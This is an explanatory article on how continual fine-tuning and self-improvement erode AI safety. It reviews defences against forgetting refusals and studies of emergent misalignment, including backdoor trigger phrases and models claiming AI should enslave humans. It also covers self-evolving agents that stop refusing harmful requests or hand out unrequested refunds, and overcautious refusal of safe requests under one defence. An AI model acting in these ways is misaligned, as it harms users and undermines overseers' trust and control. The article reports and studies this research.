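- Dark experience replay (DER) stores safety examples together with the scores that the safety-trained model gave to each possible next token.

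DER then trains the model to minimise

loss = loss on the customer's data + λ × average of (current score − stored score)²

The stored scores record both the model's refusal and how it ranked the alternatives, so they preserve more of its behaviour than the text of the refusal would.

Alssum and colleagues also tested three methods designed for safety. SafeInstr mixes safety examples into the customer's data, SafeLoRA restricts updates to directions associated with safety, and Lisa limits how far the weights drift. The table gives LLaMA2-7B's attack success rates in per cent, first with harmless data and then with poisoned data. A dash marks a combination the comparison did not include.

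| Method | Maths | Film reviews | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 66.0 / 76.7 | 6.2 / 78.3 | 46.4 / 86.9 |
| DER | 0.5 / 2.3 | 0.7 / 5.9 | 0.5 / 1.7 |
| A-GEM | 0.9 / 16.6 | 1.6 / 15.0 | 0.4 / 6.8 |
| LwF | 2.7 / 2.7 | 2.1 / 2.1 | 4.3 / 4.3 |
| Refresh learning | 0.2 / – | 0.2 / – | 0.0 / – |
| EWC | 44.8 / – | 1.6 / – | 8.7 / – |
| MagMax | 16.0 / – | 2.2 / – | 9.3 / – |
| SafeInstr | – / 5.8 | – / 6.4 | – / 7.2 |
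| Lisa | – / 1.8 | – / 6.6 | – / 1.2 |
| SafeLoRA | – / 24.4 | – / 72.4 | – / 35.5 |

With harmless data, DER lowered the model's score on the customer's task by 1 to 3 percentage points. It needed few stored examples, 250 for maths and film reviews and 500 for code. Using only 50 stored examples raised the attack success rate on poisoned maths data from 2.3% to 3.5%. Even when 30% of the maths data was harmful, the attack success rate was only 4.8%.

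Lisa and LwF were each safer than DER on some of the poisoned data. But the LwF results look odd. Its attack success rates are identical with and without poison on all three tasks, and its rate on the maths data jumped from 2.7% to 55.6% when the harmful share rose from 10% to 20%. The figures at 10% may contain an error, so it would be unwise to rely on them.

Alssum and colleagues tested two other model families, but only on maths. DER reduced the attack success rate from 83.7% to 7.1% for Mistral-7B and from 78.8% to 4.0% for Gemma-2B. Lisa reduced Gemma-2B's rate to 0.6%, but the model trained with Lisa solved only 21% of the maths problems, compared with 33% for the model trained with DER.

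DER's main drawback was unnecessary refusals. Models fine-tuned on poisoned data with DER refused between 9% and 16% of safe requests that sounded harmful, compared with about 1% after ordinary fine-tuning. A health assistant with this fault might refuse to tell a parent what to do about an overdose. The comparison doesn't include the model before fine-tuning, so DER may have either preserved existing overcaution or caused it.

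These results show that a developer can protect refusals through one round of fine-tuning, but a model that learned every night would go through hundreds of rounds.

### A pull back towards pretraining

Forgetting explains why a model loses its safety training but not how it behaves afterwards. Jiaming Ji and colleagues proposed in 2024 that language models are elastic, meaning that further training tends to pull them back towards their pretrained behaviour, because pretraining uses far more data than safety training. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues investigated which training examples pull a model back most strongly in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026).

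The researchers suspected that the examples with the largest gradients would do the most to make the model easier to attack, because a large gradient means that the example's answer differs greatly from what the model would have said. From 15,000 harmless instructions and answers, they picked 3,000 with the largest gradients, 3,000 near the middle of the range and 3,000 at random, and fine-tuned a copy of the model on each set. For Qwen-2.5-7B, the attack success rate rose from 2.1% to 18.4% with the large-gradient examples, 12.7% with the random ones and 5.8% with the middle ones. The order was the same for LLaMA-3.1-8B.

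The steep examples were mostly questions with very short answers. An aligned assistant would normally explain its answer, so an example that answers only "No" trains it away from that style. The model learned to explain its answers and to refuse in the same stage of training, which may be why an example with no harmful content can weaken both.

The evidence for a pull towards pretraining is suggestive. After training on steep examples, Qwen's predictions were closer to the pretrained model's than to the aligned model's (a KL divergence of 0.14 versus 0.25). After training on middle examples, they were about equally far from both. But LLaMA stayed much closer to its aligned version even after training on steep examples, so the pull was at best partial. Bach and colleagues also compared the slopes with the direction from the aligned weights back to the pretrained ones, and found modest agreement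 in the last layer and none in the middle layers.

Their remedy is to train only on the middle examples. They tested it on a sequence of four tasks and averaged the attack success rate over the four stages. Compared with ordinary training, it cut the rate from 37% to 10% for Qwen-2.5, from 44% to 18% for LLaMA, and from 17% to 6% for a Qwen3 model with 4 billion weights. Elastic weight consolidation helped LLaMA much less, lowering the rate from 44% to 40% in the main test. Bach and colleagues write that it made LLaMA less safe. The main test doesn't show this, but on a second set of attacks it did slightly worse than ordinary training.

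The method needs no store of safety examples, though it adds about 51% to the computation. Training on the examples with the smallest gradients kept the model safer still, but lowered task scores by 1 or 2 points. The filter would also hinder efforts to correct a model's values. If the health assistant habitually gives false reassurance, the filter would tend to remove the examples that differ most from its usual answers, which are the ones it needs to learn to stop.

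Bach and colleagues also draw on earlier evidence that small changes to a model's weights leave its refusals nearly intact until one more change makes them collapse. A developer who checked a learning model every week could therefore get good results for months and have little warning before the refusals failed.

### Drift in weights and in internal activity

Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models*, look for the cause inside the network. A layer multiplies the activity that reaches it, h, by its weights, W, and then applies a fixed function to the result. The change in that product is approximately

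W × (change in h) + h × (change in W)

A layer with a single weight of 2 and an incoming activity of 3 outputs 6. The output falls to 4 if fine-tuning lowers the activity to 2, or to 4.5 if it instead lowers the weight to 1.5. Either change could weaken a signal that produces a refusal, so Peng and colleagues argue that a defence has to constrain both. The two are not fully independent, because the activity reaching a layer for a given request can change only if weights in earlier layers have changed. But developers rarely fix every weight completely, and small changes in many layers can add up.

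The method first records the activity in each layer while the model refuses harmful requests. It then restricts weight changes to directions that this activity hardly uses. It also trains a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the activity down into separate features, and penalises changes in the features linked to refusal.

Peng and colleagues fine-tuned four models with 7 to 9 billion weights on film reviews, news and maths, then measured how often a classifier flagged their answers to malicious requests as unsafe. Constraining both the models' weights and their activity reduced the average rate of unsafe answers from 52% to 11% for Llama-2-7B, from 66% to 10% for Llama-3-8B, from 64% to 24% for Mistral-7B and from 42% to 10% for Gemma-2-9B. Accuracy on the tasks hardly changed. Constraining only one of the two also helped, but less. When half of the film-review data was harmful,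 Llama-2 still gave unsafe answers 31% of the time with both constraints.

It is still hard to predict which harmless data will do damage. If Bach and colleagues are right about short answers, film reviews should be risky because they have one-word answers. Peng and colleagues found that reviews harmed Llama-2 more than maths did, but Alssum and colleagues found that maths did far more harm (66%) than reviews (6%). The studies used different safety training and tests, so the kind of data is probably only part of the explanation.

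All these models are small by current standards, with at most 9 billion weights. The three studies also fine-tuned them on answers from other sources. Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own answers, which usually causes less forgetting, so the studies may overstate how quickly a system trained that way would stop refusing harmful requests. Peng and colleagues add that they mainly tested explicit harmful requests, not subtler failures.

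### Learning one set of preferences after another

A system that learns for years has to acquire new standards as well as new skills. In their survey, Chen and colleagues write the goal of continual alignment as a single loss to minimise:

L = L_pref + λR − γM

L_pref measures how badly the model satisfies current preferences. R, weighted by λ, measures how far the model has moved from earlier aligned versions. M is an optional term, weighted by γ, that rewards the model for drawing on a memory of past preferences.

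Suppose the health assistant's level of caution, x, was 60 after its original training, and new feedback favours 80. Without the memory term, the loss might be

(x − 80)² + λ(x − 60)²

The assistant settles at 70 when λ = 1 and at 65 when λ = 3. The formula produces a compromise, but it gives no reason to think that any level of caution from 60 to 80 is the right one.

A survey by Chen and colleagues distinguishes alignment forgetting, where a model stops meeting a standard that is still right, from alignment conflict, where it can't meet both the old and new standards. Most methods address only forgetting, and the survey found no benchmark dedicated to conflicting norms. It suggests storing safety constraints in frozen layers and preferences about helpfulness in small added modules, which would help only if someone could cleanly separate the constraints from the preferences.

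Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *LifeAlign*, trained models on six sets of human preferences in sequence, covering instruction-following, helpfulness, harmlessness and truthfulness among other things. Each example pairs a preferred answer with a rejected one. Let p be a number between 0 and 1 that rises as training moves the model towards the preferred answer. A standard method minimises −log p, and LifeAlign minimises

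−(1 − p)² log p

If p is 0.1, the extra factor is 0.81 and the model learns almost as much as usual. If p is 0.9, the factor is 0.01 and the example has hardly any effect. Training therefore concentrates on preferences the model hasn't learned or has started to lose. LifeAlign also replays some old examples. After each set, it splits the change in the weights into a new part and a part that overlaps with earlier changes, then halves the overlapping part before adding both to the model.

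A judge model scored the answers. After learning all six sets in turn, Qwen-2.5-7B averaged 57.4 with LifeAlign, 49.1 with ordinary replay and 39.7 with no protection. Training on all six sets at once gave 57.0. With LifeAlign, Qwen's scores on the earlier sets rose by 1.3 points on average as it learned the later ones, but Mistral-7B's fell by 1.7.

Of these results, this one best supports the idea that a model can acquire several values in turn and keep them. But the preferences came from existing collections, so the model never learned from the results of its own actions, and Li and colleagues leave live use to future work. The halving step could also weaken corrections. If one set of preferences had taught the assistant a bad habit, a later correction that exactly reversed the change in the weights would lie entirely in the overlapping part, so LifeAlign would apply only half of it.

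### When narrow training changes conduct broadly

Further learning can also add dispositions that nobody intended, as in emergent misalignment. Jan Betley and colleagues demonstrated this in 2025 by fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each paired with an answer that contained a security hole and didn't mention it. On eight selected questions unrelated to code, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, including claims that AI should enslave humans, while the original GPT-4o gave none.

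Forgetting doesn't explain the broad misalignment well, because the model still refused most explicitly harmful requests. The insecure code wasn't the whole cause either, because the misalignment did not appear when users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The model seems to have learned something about what kind of assistant would sabotage a user without telling them. In another version of the experiment, the model misbehaved only when a trigger phrase was present, so tests without the phrase would have missed the problem.

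Later researchers produced the effect with bad medical advice, so it directly concerns the health assistant. If feedback rewarded the assistant for reassurance it had reason to think was false, the assistant might become less trustworthy on other subjects too. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports the effect across model families and sizes, and even when training adds only the smallest possible LoRA correction. For a table of 16.8 million weights, that correction has about 8,200 numbers.

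The cause is disputed. One explanation is that the model already learned to imitate untrustworthy characters from human text, and narrow training makes it act like one of them. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) supports this by altering a small set of directions in a model's internal activity. Removing activity in those directions throughout fine-tuning cut broad misalignment from 27.7% of answers to zero. Adding the same activity to a model that never had the bad training made it misaligned. Removal worked equally well after the researchers took out the overlap between these directions and those that represent the model's usual assistant character, which suggests that it didn't work by damaging the assistant in general.

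Similar removals reduced misalignment in two other model sizes. But applying the removal to the weight updates instead of the activity had no effect. This fits Peng and colleagues' argument that constraining the weights alone may not be enough.

A model's state before the narrow training also matters. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that the activity a question produced in a model before fine-tuning could predict how aligned the model's answer would be afterwards. A developer might use this to decide which questions to test after an update. The researchers also varied the learning schedule, but did not find a good way to reduce broad misalignment while learning the narrow task equally well.

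These percentages are less reliable than they look. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* cites work in which the measured rate of misalignment changed substantially when different judges scored the same answers. A model that has become less competent can also look misaligned. The paper's benchmark therefore compares each harmful training set with a similar harmless one, and reports ability, coherence and refusals alongside eight kinds of misaligned behaviour.

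### Agents that make themselves less safe

In these experiments, people chose the training data. In *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025), Shuai Shao and colleagues instead studied agents that improve themselves, and called the harmful changes they found "misevolution". They examined four ways an agent can change: training its own model, building up memories, making or adopting tools, and redesigning the sequence of steps it follows. The agents became less safe in all four cases, although nobody was trying to corrupt them.

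One coding agent ran on a model with 480 billion weights, far larger than those in the fine-tuning studies. It refused about 99% of harmful coding requests at first, but only about 54% after it had built up memories of its own past work. Its weights never changed, so neither forgetting nor a pull towards pretraining can explain the drop. The memories recorded successful work, which apparently made the agent more likely to carry out requests it would otherwise have refused. Telling the agent to treat its memories only as references helped but did not restore its original caution.

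In another case, a customer-service agent's memories showed that refunds earned good ratings, so the agent began to offer refunds customers hadn't asked for. Better protection against forgetting would not have fixed this, because the agent had learned correctly from ratings that did not represent the company's interests.

### Changing one value and keeping the rest

Sometimes a developer wants an old value to change. She might want the health assistant to stop reassuring people without grounds but still be kind, respect privacy and answer questions about overdoses. Most of the defences above would also resist this change. With DER, she would have to store examples of the behaviour she wants to keep and leave out examples of the fault.

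Character training is the most direct way to instil chosen traits. *Side Effects of Character Training* proposes a useful way to check the results, which is to train several models, each on a different constitution, and score every model on all the constitutions. A model's score on its own constitution shows whether the training worked, and changes in its other scores reveal side effects. Most of the models acquired the intended values. For the health assistant, a developer would want its honesty score to rise and its kindness and privacy scores to stay the same.

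A model that keeps learning might need a little character training each day, on a schedule like Composer's, as *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* proposes. But Composer's cycle, as Jackson and colleagues describe it, includes no character training, and none of their reported results measure the model's values, so the proposal is untested.

A simple calculation shows why nightly character training might work. Suppose each day's work moves the assistant 1 point away from honesty, and each night's training removes 10% of the total gap. The gap levels off at 9 points, because the next day's work raises it to 10 and the training brings it back to 9. Without the training, it would reach 180 points after 180 days. If the training removed half the gap each night, the gap would level off at 1 point. But this assumes that the training covers the drifting value. A value that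 nobody thought to include would continue to drift. The assistant might also learn to behave well only in situations that resemble the training.

### Whether experience has improved any model's values

No published study shows a model's values improving through a long run of real consequences. LifeAlign comes closest to showing that a model can keep several values as it learns, but it used preferences collected in advance. Composer learns from real users, but Cursor measured how well it worked as a product. The self-improving agents learned from their own experience and became less safe.

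A convincing experiment would need a job with clear results, where a month of bad work would do little lasting harm. Tutoring would suit it better than health advice. Nearly every student eventually sits an exam, and a tutor can either tell students what they haven't understood or make them feel good. Exam results should favour honesty over flattery, but they could also reward teaching exam tricks or helping students cheat, so the experiment could show the tutor's values getting either better or worse.

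Researchers would run several groups of a current flagship model for a school year, with at least ten separate copies in each group because a single copy might improve or decline by chance. One group would stay frozen, and another would stay frozen but keep written notes. A third would update its weights from exam results, and a fourth would do the same but also receive regular character training. The developer would retrain a fifth group every few months.

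A sixth group would update its weights from shuffled exam results, so each copy would learn from the results of students it hadn't taught. If these copies became as honest as those that learned from their own students' results, the improvement could not have come from the consequences of their teaching.

Every month, people who didn't know which group a copy belonged to would judge its behaviour. Some test cases would involve tutoring, such as a student who is confident in a wrong answer. Others would be unrelated to exams and would check, for example, whether the model admits its own mistakes, protects a stranger's privacy, or refuses harmful requests without refusing harmless ones. The researchers would not use these tests to accept or reject updates.

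At the end of the year, they would remove the exam reward, train the copies on unrelated work for a month and test them again. A copy that was more honest only with students would have learned to tutor better. If a copy had also become more honest in situations the exam reward had not covered, and stayed that way after the month of unrelated work, that would be much stronger evidence that its values had improved.
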